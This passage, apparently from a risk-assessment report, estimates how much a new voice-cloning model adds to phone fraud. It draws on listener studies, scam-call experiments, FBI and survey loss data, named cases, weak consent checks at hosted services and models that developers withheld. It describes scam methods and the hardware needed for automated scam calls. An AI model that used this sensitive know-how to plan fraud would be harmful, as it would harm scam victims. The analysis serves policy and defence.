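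The evidence also doesn't establish how well an 80-year-old would detect a cloned voice on a phone call. Sun and colleagues report that older people were more susceptible in the 2021 game. Müller and Choong found no trend with age in 2026, but their analysis covered players aged 18 to 49. Barrington's team found no effect of age either, but their listeners, who were up to 77 years old, had an average age of 35. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* links an age-related decline in recognising AI speech to difficulty processing its rhythm and melody, not to hearing loss. Hearing may still matter in other ways. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found that deaf and hard-of-hearing participants detected deepfakes less accurately than hearing participants, though the clips combined video and sound.

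### Whether the listener acts

Distress scams worked before voice cloning existed. A caller claimed to be a grandchild in trouble, and tears or a bad line explained why the voice sounded wrong. In Tang and Groh's study, more than a quarter of answers mistook two similar-sounding people for one, even though listeners had clear audio and time to listen. *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* found that people tend to hear two young voices, or two female voices, as the same speaker, which probably helped some scam callers. Some scams that succeed with a cloned voice would therefore have succeeded without one.

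*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes an early field experiment in which 3,000 university staff, unaware of the study, received automated calls. Each of ten versions of the call went to 300 people, and two versions differed only in whether the voice was synthetic or human. The researchers highlighted a spoofed caller ID as the significant factor. With 300 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, such as a rise in success from 10% to 18%, so it could have missed a modest effect of the voice.

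By 2024, software could conduct the whole conversation. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) recruited 240 people to play a secretary at a fictional company and gave them made-up confidential information. Each took three calls from an AI system with a stock voice, and in one call the system tried to obtain something confidential. Overall, 52% of participants disclosed it. The rate was 77% in the group with the least warning about such calls and 33% in the group with the most.

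These rates are a poor estimate of success against real victims, because the participants had nothing of their own to lose and the task encouraged them to be helpful. The experiment also had no human callers for comparison, so it cannot show whether automation made the calls more or less persuasive. Its most useful finding for an uplift estimate may be the effect of warnings, which changed the success rate by 44 percentage points. By comparison, existing clones and genuine recordings differ by 10 points in Tang and Groh's study, which measured belief rather than disclosure.

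*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2026) was a much larger study and did include human callers. It gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked whether they would comply. The recordings came from leading voice models and from people. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply, rising to 36% for the relative-in-distress scam. Some models were rated about the same as human voices or slightly higher.

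The 36% does not isolate the effect of cloning, because the distress scams differed from the others in story as well as voice. It also includes participants who were unsure, and no one risked any money. The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller, but someone who has just decided to comply is likely to rate the caller as persuasive, which weakens this evidence.

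Heiding and colleagues concluded that the main risk is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. They estimated that scam calls by human operators lose money at US wages, while calls by several of the AI systems would be profitable. In the uplift formula this is a volume effect. Its size depends on what scammers pay their callers, since a call centre in a low-wage country would save less by automating.

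*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) is the closest experiment to a real distress scam, but also the smallest, with seven pairs of relatives or friends. Researchers cloned one person's voice and used it to call the other from what appeared to be a trusted number. Participants found the combination highly persuasive, especially for family emergencies. But every call used both the voice and the number, and given Tu's result, it is hard to know how much of the persuasion came from the number. Participants suggested a family code word as a defence, which would work just as well against a perfect clone.

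### A trial that would measure the difference

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people are more likely to pay a scammer who uses a new voice model than one who uses the best substitute. A controlled trial could test this. Participants would agree in advance to research that might include deceptive calls, without knowing when the calls would come or what they would be about. Each would nominate a relative who consented to having their voice cloned. The researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups.

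| Arm | Voice on the call | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human impostor | A person of the same sex and a similar age and accent | Success without cloning |
| Existing clone | The relative's voice from the best substitute | *s*₀ |
| New model | The relative's voice from the model under review | *s*₁ |

The script, phone line and displayed number would be the same for the new model, the existing clone and the human impostor. Researchers would provide money for the study, record whether each participant tried to send it, and explain everything immediately afterwards. The difference between the new model and the existing clone is the *s*₁ − *s*₀ term in the quality effect. The difference between the existing clone and the human impostor is part of the baseline.

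The effect of the voice alone is harder to isolate in conversation, because if one system also replies faster or more cleverly, the trial will measure the whole system. For voice conversion, the same actor could make every call, with only the software changing. A trial comparing two text-to-speech models would need the same language model to write the replies for both.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the trial must detect. For a comparison of two arms with success rates *p*₀ and *p*₁, each arm needs roughly

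$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the existing clone succeeds on 10% of calls and the new model on 12%, then *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) is 0.09 and *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) is 0.1056, which sum to 0.1956. Multiplying by 2.8² (about 7.85) gives 1.535, and dividing that by 0.02² (0.0004) gives about 3,840 people in each arm, or 11,520 across the three arms.

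| Existing clone | New model | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 12% | 3,840 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,750 |
| 30% | 32% | 8,390 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Comparing all three arms with each other, using a stricter test to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, would require about 5,120 people in each arm.

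Recruiting participants for the larger trial would be harder than paying them. Figueiredo's team paid £12 an hour for sessions of about 15 minutes, and at that rate 11,520 people would cost about £35,000. But the team got 240 usable participants from 1,099 volunteers, so the larger trial might need about 53,000 volunteers, each with a willing relative. Using strangers' voices would be far easier, but it would remove the familiar voice that makes a distress scam work.

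A trial that found no difference would still limit how large the difference could be. If both clones succeeded on 10% of calls with 3,840 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1.3 to +1.3 points. The developer could rule out a rise to 12% but not a rise to 11%, and a rise to 11% would mean a tenth more victims for the same number of calls.

Asking for consent would distort the result somewhat. People who expect a deceptive call are more careful, as the effect of Figueiredo's warnings suggests, so the trial would probably understate success in every arm. The difference between arms could grow or shrink. Alert participants might listen to the voice more closely, making a better clone matter more, or they might hang up on any request for money, making it matter less.

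### The ceiling effect

Once listeners accept clones as often as real recordings, improving the clones further does not make listeners more likely to believe them, because a clone cannot sound more like someone than that person does. The quality effect from the voice alone then falls to zero. Lavan's team looked for an exception, because people sometimes judge AI-generated faces to be real more often than photographs of real faces. They found no such effect for voices overall, although a few clones sounded more real than the people they copied.

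The ceiling limits payment too. Let *b* be the share of listeners who accept the voice, *r* the share of those listeners who pay, and *q* the share who pay without accepting the voice. The success rate is

$$s=b\,r+(1-b)\,q$$

and if a new model changes only *b*, from *b*₀ to *b*₁, the gain is

$$s_1-s_0=(b_1-b_0)(r-q)$$

In the table, *b* comes from Tang and Groh's results, and the payment rates are invented for illustration, at 15% for listeners who accept the voice and 2% for the others.

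| Voice | Listeners who accept it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human impostor | 26% | 5.4% |
| Existing clone | 59% | 9.7% |
| Perfect clone | 69% | 11.0% |

Existing clones have already added 4.3 points to what a human impostor would achieve, and a perfect model could add only 1.3 more. A trial designed to detect a 2-point rise would probably miss that gain, which would take about 8,600 people in each arm to detect. A listening test is more useful than a payment trial here, because each listener can judge dozens of clips and the difference in belief is nearly eight times as large as the difference in payment. It would still require a separate estimate of *r* − *q*. Comparing people who believed the voice with people who didn't would probably overestimate it, since trusting people are more likely both to believe the caller and to pay.

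The ceiling depends on the listener and the voice. A mother might accept nearly every genuine recording of her daughter and far fewer clones, which would leave much more room for improvement than the 10 points in the table. There may also be more room with accented speakers, unscripted conversation, and languages whose existing tools are poor. A developer who finds a *d′* near 0 for read English sentences has shown that little room is left for that kind of speech, and would have to repeat the test for the other cases.

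Persuasion may have no such ceiling. Listeners in Lavan's study rated clones as more dominant than human voices, and rated generic AI voices as more trustworthy even though they sounded less human. If a new model's delivery made listeners more willing to comply, *r* would rise while *b* stayed the same, and only an experiment that recorded what people did would detect the change.

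## What fraud records show

Experiments can estimate how often a cloned voice fools a bank or a listener. The uplift formula also includes the number of existing attempts and the average loss, and the main evidence on both comes from victims' reports to the authorities and their answers to surveys.

### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count AI-related complaints separately. Of the 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) were AI-related, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.877 billion in reported losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints, mostly because of investment fraud.

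| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all reported losses to this type | Average AI-related loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% | $224,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% | $30,000 |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% | $18,000 |
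| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% | $27,000 |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. The FBI mentions voice cloning as one of several methods. A single $25 million theft would have nearly doubled the year's AI-related losses from this type of fraud.

Distress scams are part of the confidence and romance category. The FBI puts losses to them at over $5 million, about 0.02% of all reported losses and 0.6% of AI-related losses. It does not give the number of complaints, but if losses averaged $30,000, as they did for AI-related complaints in the category, $5 million would mean about 165 complaints. The FBI's wording does not make clear whether the $5 million covers all distress scams or only calls with cloned voices, but WFTV's *AI voice cloning scams cost victims millions*, citing the security company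 Trend Micro, reports it as losses to AI voice cloning alone.

The FBI gives each complaint one crime type, so the rows of the table do not overlap. Staff can also label a complaint of any type "AI-related", "cryptocurrency" or both. The two labels overlap heavily. The FBI reports that $659 million of the AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency, although another table in the same report gives $742 million. The AI-related rows in the breakdown by type add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which omits 40% of the AI-related complaints and 11% of the losses.

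The label means only that the information in a complaint refers to AI. It could therefore include a victim of a fake investment fund that boasted of AI trading software, even if the criminals used no AI, but exclude a mother who sent money to a caller using a cloned voice and never suspected it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud also don't realise how far AI was involved. It has no label for cloned voices, and the $632 million covers chatbot conversations and fake videos as well as imitated speech.

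Dollar totals also leave out some of the harm. The FBI describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, apparently to get into a company's network, and the company may lose no money at first. Extortion accounts for 1,764 AI-related complaints, the second most of any type, but only $2.9 million in losses.

The FBI did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so its figures cannot yet show whether AI-related fraud is growing. Growth in a whole category of fraud is a poor proxy. Reported government impersonation rose from 17,367 complaints in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, but only 260 of the 2025 complaints mention AI. Even if no 2024 complaints had mentioned AI, those 260 would account for less than 2% of the increase.

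### How much fraud goes unreported

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. More than a million were about impostors, who took $3.5 billion. These totals cannot be added to the FBI's, because victims can report to both agencies and the FTC referred almost 700 reports to the FBI's complaint center in 2024 (FTC, 2025). The FTC (2025) also states that the vast majority of frauds are never reported to the FTC.

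A survey can reach victims who told no one in authority. For Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), the polling company questioned 5,173 American adults from a panel that it recruits mainly by dialling random phone numbers. It defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, and found that 5.8% of adults had been victims in 2025, with an average loss of $4,371. Multiplying these by the adult population gives the total:

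$$0.058\times267{,}241{,}508\times\$4{,}371\approx\$68\text{ billion}$$

The average depends on a few very large losses, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion. Respondents also described only the costliest scam in their household, which lowers the estimated total.

Victims or members of their households said that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. With 472 scams in the sample, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 15%. The figure also depends on respondents' own judgement and covers fake text and images as well as voices. Taking 12% of $68 billion would not give a reliable total for AI scams, because the 12% is a share of scams rather than of money, and AI scams may cost more or less than others.

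Just over half of victims told Gallup they had reported the scam to a bank, but only 13% had reported it to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The rate rose with the size of the loss.

| Amount lost | Reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement |
|---|---|
| Under $125 | 3% |
| $125 to $1,999 | 11% |
| $2,000 or more | 20% |

This pattern helps explain why the FTC's $15.9 billion is about 23% of Gallup's total, even though victims reported only 13% of scams. The 20% rate is more relevant for a distress scam that costs thousands of dollars, and it suggests multiplying reported losses by about five. The multiplier for losses reported to the FBI alone would be larger. Across all sizes of loss, 7% of scams reached federal law enforcement, and 13% reached either federal law enforcement or the FTC. If that ratio also holds for large losses, federal law enforcement hears of about 11% of them,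 and the multiplier is about nine. Both multipliers are imprecise because only 59 respondents described a scam that reached either the FTC or the federal government.

Other estimates of unreported fraud vary more. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the FTC estimates that people aged 60 and over actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion that year, depending on the method, or 4 to 34 times the reported amount.

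beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives estimates for 2025 from the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, of $148.2 billion for all online scams and crimes and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both are about seven times the FBI's figures. The group seems to have applied one multiplier throughout, which assumes that victims of AI fraud report at the same rate as other victims and always mention the AI. The estimate therefore adds no information about AI's share beyond the FBI's 4.3%.

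Under-reporting and missed labels combine. Let *T* be the true loss to scams with cloned voices, *r* the share that victims report, *m* the share of reported losses where the victim mentions AI, and *F* the reported losses that get the label wrongly. The recorded loss is then

$$R=r\,m\,T+F$$

Suppose the true loss from AI-enabled fraud is $100 million, victims report 20% of it, half of those reports mention AI, and no reports are mislabeled. Recorded losses would then be $10 million. If public awareness raised the share of reports that mention AI from 50% to 75%, recorded losses would rise to $15 million with no increase in crime. This effect will probably account for some of the growth in AI-related complaints over the next few years.

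### Why company surveys give much higher figures

Companies that sell protection against unwanted calls report far more voice cloning. Hiya's *State of the Call 2026* (2026) covers over 12,000 people in six countries, and one in four of the Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year. *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (Lindberg, 2026) gives a figure of 29.7% from an online survey of 1,614 American adults for Truecaller, which makes a caller ID app.

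Part of the difference comes from what each source counts. Hiya and Truecaller asked about calls received, while Gallup and the FBI mostly count money lost, and most scam calls fail. But the gap remains for losses. In Truecaller's survey, 24.8% of people said they had lost money to a scam, over four times Gallup's 5.8%. Of those, 53% had also received a deepfake call, so about 13% of all respondents reported both. Gallup's figures imply that about 0.7% of adults lost money to a scam they thought involved AI.

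People also have to recognise a deepfake call before they can report one, and they often get this wrong. In Müller and Choong's 2026 listening game, players called 36% of the real voices synthetic. A much lower error rate would be enough to produce the survey results, because Americans receive an average of 9.9 unwanted calls a week according to Hiya, or about 515 a year. A person who mistakes one ordinary unwanted call in 2,000 for a deepfake has a 23% chance of doing so at least once a year. People ignore many of these calls, but if they listened to only a tenth of them, one mistake in 200 would give the same result. A survey could therefore find that about a quarter of people had received a deepfake call in the past year even if nobody had.

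Survey results also depend on how respondents are recruited. Pew Research Center warns that online samples open to anyone attract people who rush through surveys for the reward without answering truthfully, which causes especially large errors for rare experiences. *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help*, from the survey research company SSRS, puts the possible overstatement at "orders of magnitude". Hiya does not explain in its announcement how it found its respondents, and Lindberg says only that the research company Centiment ran Truecaller's survey online.

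Careless answers probably do not explain the whole gap. If careless respondents said yes half the time, 43% of Truecaller's sample would have to be careless to turn 5.8% into 24.8%. If they always said yes, 20% would have to be careless, which is easier to believe but still high. Differences in wording may account for some of the rest.

Careless answers would distort another of Lindberg's findings more. Among people who had lost money, 53% had received a deepfake call, compared with 22% of those whom scammers had targeted without success. Lindberg concludes that deepfakes more than double the chance that a scam succeeds. A developer might be tempted to use that to estimate how much voice cloning adds to the success rate.

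The same pattern could appear with no effect at all. Suppose 10% of respondents say yes to everything. Among the other 90%, one in ten has lost money and one in five has received a deepfake call, with no connection between the two. Then 19% of the whole sample report a loss, and 62% of those people report a deepfake call, compared with 20% of everyone else. The real survey may contain some true effect, but this comparison cannot show how much, or whether people lost the money in the deepfake call.

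The surveys are better evidence of what people believe and do. In Truecaller's survey, 82% of respondents said they had ignored important calls or texts in the past year for fear of a scam. The FBI's loss figures don't include this harm from phone fraud.

### Named cases and the evidence behind them

Individual cases can include details that fraud totals leave out, such as how the call went and which tool the criminal used. Information about the tool is rarely available, as five of the best-known cases show.

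| Case | Loss or effect | Evidence of a cloned voice | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy company, 2019 | $243,000 | The victim recognised his boss's accent and intonation | Not identified |
| New Hampshire robocall, 2024 | Thousands of voters heard a fake President Biden; effect on turnout unknown | Recordings, expert analysis and the account of the man who made it | ElevenLabs, a hosted service |
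| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | About $25 million | Police account, and the company's confirmation | Not named publicly |
| Impersonation of Marco Rubio, 2025 | At least five officials contacted; no known loss | Voicemails, and a State Department warning | Not named publicly |
| Sharon Brightwell, Florida, 2025 | $15,000 | She recognised her daughter's voice | Not identified |

In the 2019 case, the head of the British company thought he was talking to the chief executive of its German parent, who wanted an urgent payment to a supplier in Hungary. The account came from the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. Its fraud expert believed the criminals had used commercial voice software, but this was an informed guess, and a skilled human mimic could have produced the same call.

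An employee of the engineering firm Arup was suspicious of a message about a secret transaction, but was reassured by a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling $25 million. Arup later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images. Nobody can say how much of the loss to attribute to the voices, since the employee might have refused to pay after a phone call alone.

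Someone impersonating US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, and left voicemails for at least two of them. Officials described the attempts as unsophisticated and unsuccessful. The FBI had warned about messages impersonating senior US officials weeks earlier, in May 2025. A fraud database would record no loss from these attempts, although a successful one could have exposed government information.

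Brightwell's call was a typical distress scam. A crying woman who sounded like her daughter said she had caused a car accident, and a supposed lawyer then asked for bail money in cash. Brightwell handed over $15,000 before her family reached her daughter. Similar reports continue. In 2026, Arshad described a fake kidnapping in which scammers cloned a daughter's voice.

A victim's recognition of the voice is only limited evidence of cloning, because listeners also mistake similar-sounding people for each other. In Tang and Groh's experiment, listeners accepted clones as the same person in 59% of answers, and similar-sounding real people in 26%. Suppose one distress scam in five uses a clone and the rest use human impostors who sound as similar as the real people in the experiment. Of every 100 calls, listeners would accept about 12 of the 20 clones and 21 of the 80 impostors, so a call that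 convinced the listener would have a 36% chance of using a clone, up from 20%. The chance would be higher if most impostors sound less like the relative, and lower if a bad phone line hides the differences between voices.

The New Hampshire case is much better documented. Two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received calls in which a voice like Joe Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Many voters kept recordings, which the security company Pindrop linked to ElevenLabs. A magician, Paul Carpenter, then told reporters that he had made the audio with ElevenLabs for a political consultant, Steve Kramer. ElevenLabs reportedly suspended the account responsible. The US communications regulator fined Kramer $6 million, but a state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

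Distress scams seldom leave this much evidence, because few families record the call. Hosted services are also easier to identify, since a provider can search its own accounts and generated clips, while nobody keeps such records for a model that a criminal runs at home. Even if criminals used open and hosted tools equally often, the known cases would mostly involve hosted ones. The fact that no open model was named in these five cases is therefore almost no evidence that criminals avoid open models.

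### What the records can say about one release

Losses to AI-related fraud in the United States reached at least hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, if most of the FBI's labels are right. Most of the losses came from investment fraud, and reported distress scams accounted for a small part. Actual losses could be several times larger than reported losses, but distress scams would still be a small part of the total unless their victims report far less often than victims of investment fraud.

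Fraud records provide much less information about how much fraud one voice model would add. Ordinary changes in reporting and crime would hide a rise caused by its release. Reported losses to confidence and romance fraud rose by about $19 million between 2023 and 2024, and by $257 million between 2024 and 2025. If a new model had doubled the FBI's $5 million figure for distress scams in 2025, the extra $5 million would have been 2% of that year's increase in the category.

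Knowing which tool each criminal used would help estimate one term in the formula, the share *a* of existing attempts that switch to a new model. Investigators would need recordings and a reliable way to match them to a generator, even when a phone line has compressed the audio or someone has trained the model further. Without both, a developer cannot tell whether a loss in the FBI's figures involved its own model, another company's, or a human impostor.

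Tracing scams to a model would still not measure its uplift. Suppose investigators trace 300 successful scams in a year to a new open model, with an average loss of $10,000, or $3 million in total. If 280 of those scams would have succeeded anyway with an older tool, the marginal uplift is 20 scams, or $200,000. If the criminals would otherwise have committed no fraud, it is the full $3 million. Both situations would produce the same fraud records, so the developer also needs to know what alternatives those criminals had.

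## Existing cloning tools, and what withholding a model changes

When a developer withholds a voice model, criminals can still use the tools that others have published or sell. Those tools are the baseline for measuring the uplift from any new release, and how quickly they improve determines how long withholding can make a difference.

### Tools available in late 2026

The table describes the main types. Individual tools vary a good deal within each.

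| Type of tool | Reference clip | What the user needs | Languages | Live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Seconds to a minute | A web browser, often with a subscription | Dozens | On some services |
| Small open text-to-speech model | Seconds | An ordinary computer | Usually a few | Yes |
| Large open text-to-speech model | Seconds | A powerful graphics card | Usually a few | On some models |
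| Open voice conversion model | Seconds | A home computer, often with a graphics card | Depends largely on the caller's own speech | Yes |

Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company McAfee that scammers need about three seconds of speech to clone a voice. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open cloning models and found that similarity to the target rose quickly as the clip lengthened from a few seconds to roughly 8 to 12, then levelled off for most models. A new model that needed three seconds instead of ten would probably add few potential victims, since one short video usually contains ten seconds of speech.

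Live cloning is no longer rare either. In letters published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan cites a 2025 study in which researchers at the security company NCC Group found that people with limited money and technical skill could get what they needed to clone a voice in real time.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the hardware that a fully automated scam call would need. The simulated system transcribes what the victim says, has a language model write a reply, and turns the reply into speech, all within one or two seconds. Puri measured the workload of each step on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and simulated many combinations of model size and speech length. Puri then gave the estimates a tenfold margin in each direction, to allow for overlooked tasks and for more efficient software.

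Much of the estimated range fell within the capacity of one V100 GPU or one Apple M2 Ultra, a chip sold in desktop computers. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would exceed the highest estimate for every kind of abuse in the study, including phishing and disinformation campaigns.

Hardware therefore probably stops few organised criminals, but Puri's study is weak evidence about anything else. The speech model Puri measured, Meta's MMS-TTS, reads text aloud and does not clone voices. Puri also assumed the model would speak only three to five tokens, or a few words, in the time allowed, and did not test how the voice sounded or whether anyone would believe the call.

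Limits on computing power would not help much, because a limit low enough to stop a scammer would also block scientific research that needs more computation. Puri estimated that the computation for one academic experiment, predicting the structures of 559 proteins, could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

### The gap between open and closed models

Publishing a closed model would greatly improve the quality of criminals' voice clones only if the model is much better than the tools they can already use. There is little public evidence on how far ahead closed models are. No 2026 benchmark seems to have tested open and closed cloning models on the same voices for similarity, listener preference and intelligibility. Jin and colleagues measured similarity and intelligibility, but only for open models.

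Müller and Choong's listening game allows a rough comparison of commercial and open models. Players caught a smaller share of fakes from commercial services than from flow-matching or token-by-token systems. If those systems are mostly open models, the detection rate for open models was about 5 to 15 percentage points higher on average. The best open models could still be as hard to detect as the commercial ones, and a criminal can choose the best.

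Open models also vary in quality, so a developer who compared its new model with a mediocre open one would overestimate the uplift. Jin and colleagues measured the word error rate, the share of words that transcription software gets wrong, when the models read long passages. Errors rose for every model, but far less for some than for others.

The best tool a criminal can get may well be closed, if the company that hosts it does not check who is using it.

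### Consent checks at hosted services

In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six commercial services took no basic steps to stop people cloning a voice without permission. The researchers used existing recordings of a Consumer Reports employee. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a ticked box or a similar declaration that the user had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript and Resemble AI did somewhat better, but their checks were unreliable. Claburn reported in The Register that four of the six companies opened accounts for anyone who gave a name and an email address.

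The test was small, and it cannot show how many criminals use these services or how often a company catches them afterwards. But it shows that a criminal didn't need open weights to clone a voice in 2025. For that purpose, the weakest service matters more than the average one, because a criminal can go to a sixth company after five refuse.

Pressure on the companies has grown since. In *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, Consumer Reports asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate them. In April 2026, Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED. ElevenLabs told Axios that it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and uses automated and human reviews to find violations. The other three did not immediately respond.

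In her letters, Hassan also asked how many users had tried to clone a voice without consent, and how many of them each company had caught before and after it generated the clone. A developer estimating uplift would want these numbers. Honest answers would be among the few direct counts of attempted misuse, though they would leave out everyone the companies never noticed.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, alleges that Speechify's checks still did little in July 2026. The testers cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure. They also had the service read scripts from known scams, including a grandchild's plea for bail money, and it refused none of the scripts the complaint lists. Cloning came with a plan advertised at $19 a month but billed annually at $228. These are an advocacy group's allegations, and no court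 has ruled on them.

Two months later, Speechify tightened its rules for software developers who clone voices through its programming interface. *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that they must now obtain proof that the speaker agreed. On September 23, 2026, the company switched off the old method, which required only the speaker's name and email address. The federation had tested the consumer website, so the change does not settle its complaint.

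Stronger checks need not be expensive. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a system that clones a voice only after the speaker reads aloud a new consent sentence, written by a language model for each session. A company could add this check to any model, but anyone running open weights could leave it out. Claburn reports that the Consumer Reports study's author acknowledged that open-source tools complicate the case for safeguards at hosted services.

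Better checks at hosted services would reduce fraud but raise the uplift of the next open release. In the running invented example, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed with existing tools, and a new open model adds $11,000 of harm. Suppose hosted services tighten their checks, and criminals who fall back on weaker tools succeed only 1.5% of the time.

| | Harm without the release | Harm with the release | Uplift |
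|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks at hosted services | $20,000 | $31,000 | $11,000 |
| Strong checks at hosted services | $15,000 | $28,500 | $13,500 |

Total harm falls in both columns, but the new model now gives criminals more capability that they could not get elsewhere. A developer who justifies publishing weights by pointing to lax competitors should repeat the calculation when those competitors become stricter.

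Hosted services can also shut down. *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026), published by Lovo's rival Resemble AI, reported in June that Lovo was in bankruptcy. If a bankrupt service shuts down, criminals can no longer use it, but they can keep using an open model after its developer closes.

### Where a new release could still add something

Language is probably the largest gap in existing tools. Lovo advertises voices in 100 languages, according to Hassan's letter to the company, but that does not show how good the clones are in each. Saygili and colleagues found that open Turkish systems differ tenfold in intelligibility.

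The effect on fraud could be considerable. The earlier payment example assumed that 15% of listeners who believe the voice pay, compared with 2% of those who do not. Suppose that in some language listeners accept only 35% of clones from the best existing tool, and a new model raises this to the 59% that Tang and Groh measured for English clones. The success rate of scam calls would rise by about 3 percentage points (0.24 × 13). In English, even a perfect clone would add only 1.3 points.

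Open models also still express emotion poorly. Jin and colleagues gave them robocall scripts with explicit style cues and had an AI model judge whether the speech matched the emotion in the text. The scores were lower and more variable than for ordinary sentences, although scam scripts usually carry stronger feelings. A text-to-speech model that could sound convincingly frightened might therefore help scammers who pretend to be in distress, even if it copied voices no better than other models. It would have less of an advantage over voice conversion, where a human caller supplies the emotion.

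Existing tools have partly caught up on live conversation. Brookman (2025, *Statement of Justin Brookman*) told a US Senate subcommittee that software could already change a scammer's voice and face during a call. A new live model would therefore add to misuse only if it had less delay, was more reliable or was easier to use than those tools. The ability to generate very long recordings, such as the 45 minutes that one open model can produce, is useful for podcasts but adds little to a phone scam that lasts a few minutes.

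Lowering the cost of an attempt can bring in new attempts, but further cuts have less effect. Brookman cites research in which AI cut the cost of a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents. An attempt breaks even when its success rate equals its cost divided by the average gain from a success. If a scam earns $1,000 when it succeeds and every attempt has other costs of 50 cents, that cut lowers the break-even success rate from 0.51% to 0.062%. Making the message free would lower it only to 0.05%.

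| Cost of generating the message | Total cost per attempt | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $4.60 | $5.10 | 0.51% |
| $0.12 | $0.62 | 0.062% |
| $0.01 | $0.51 | 0.051% |

The first price cut makes it worthwhile to target people who are one-eighth as likely to pay. The second changes very little, because generating the message is no longer the main expense. Brookman's figures are for written messages, but the same would apply to voice once generating the audio costs less than the phone line and collecting the money.

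### Three models that developers held back

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have each restricted a voice cloning model because of misuse.

| | Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Voicebox (Meta) | VibeVoice-TTS (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company held back | Wide access to cloning | The model and its code | The code, 11 days after release |
| Stated reason | Potential misuse, especially in an election year | Potential misuse | Uses inconsistent with the stated intent |
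| Published evidence of added harm | None | None | A statement that misuse had occurred, without details |
| Comparable open model | VoiceCraft, eight days earlier | F5-TTS, 16 months later | Copies of the same model, with no delay |

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) explained why the company was showing Voice Engine to the public without releasing it widely. It described the risks in general terms and did not compare the model with existing tools. It also said that anyone who broadly releases such technology should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and should block voices that sound too much like prominent people.

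OpenAI has since widened access slowly. In March 2025, The Decoder reported that Voice Engine was still limited to OpenAI's own products and a few selected customers, and that the audio features of a newer model, GPT-4o, appeared to have replaced it. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices that December, but still only for eligible customers. By October 2026, any OpenAI API customer could create a new voice from a written description, though OpenAI's rules prohibit asking for an imitation of a named person. Copying a voice from a recording still required approval, and each organisation could have at most 20 such voices.

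VoiceCraft was already public when OpenAI previewed its voice model, but it may have been a poorer substitute. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two, so withholding OpenAI's model may have prevented a lot of additional misuse from better cloning quality, or none.

Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023 and withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse. It did publish a paper describing the method, which other researchers could use, and reported building a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. F5-TTS, released in October 2024, uses flow matching and learns by filling in missing stretches of speech, as Voicebox does. Open models with other designs had appeared sooner, so the 16 months between Voicebox and F5-TTS is probably an upper limit on the delay that Meta achieved.

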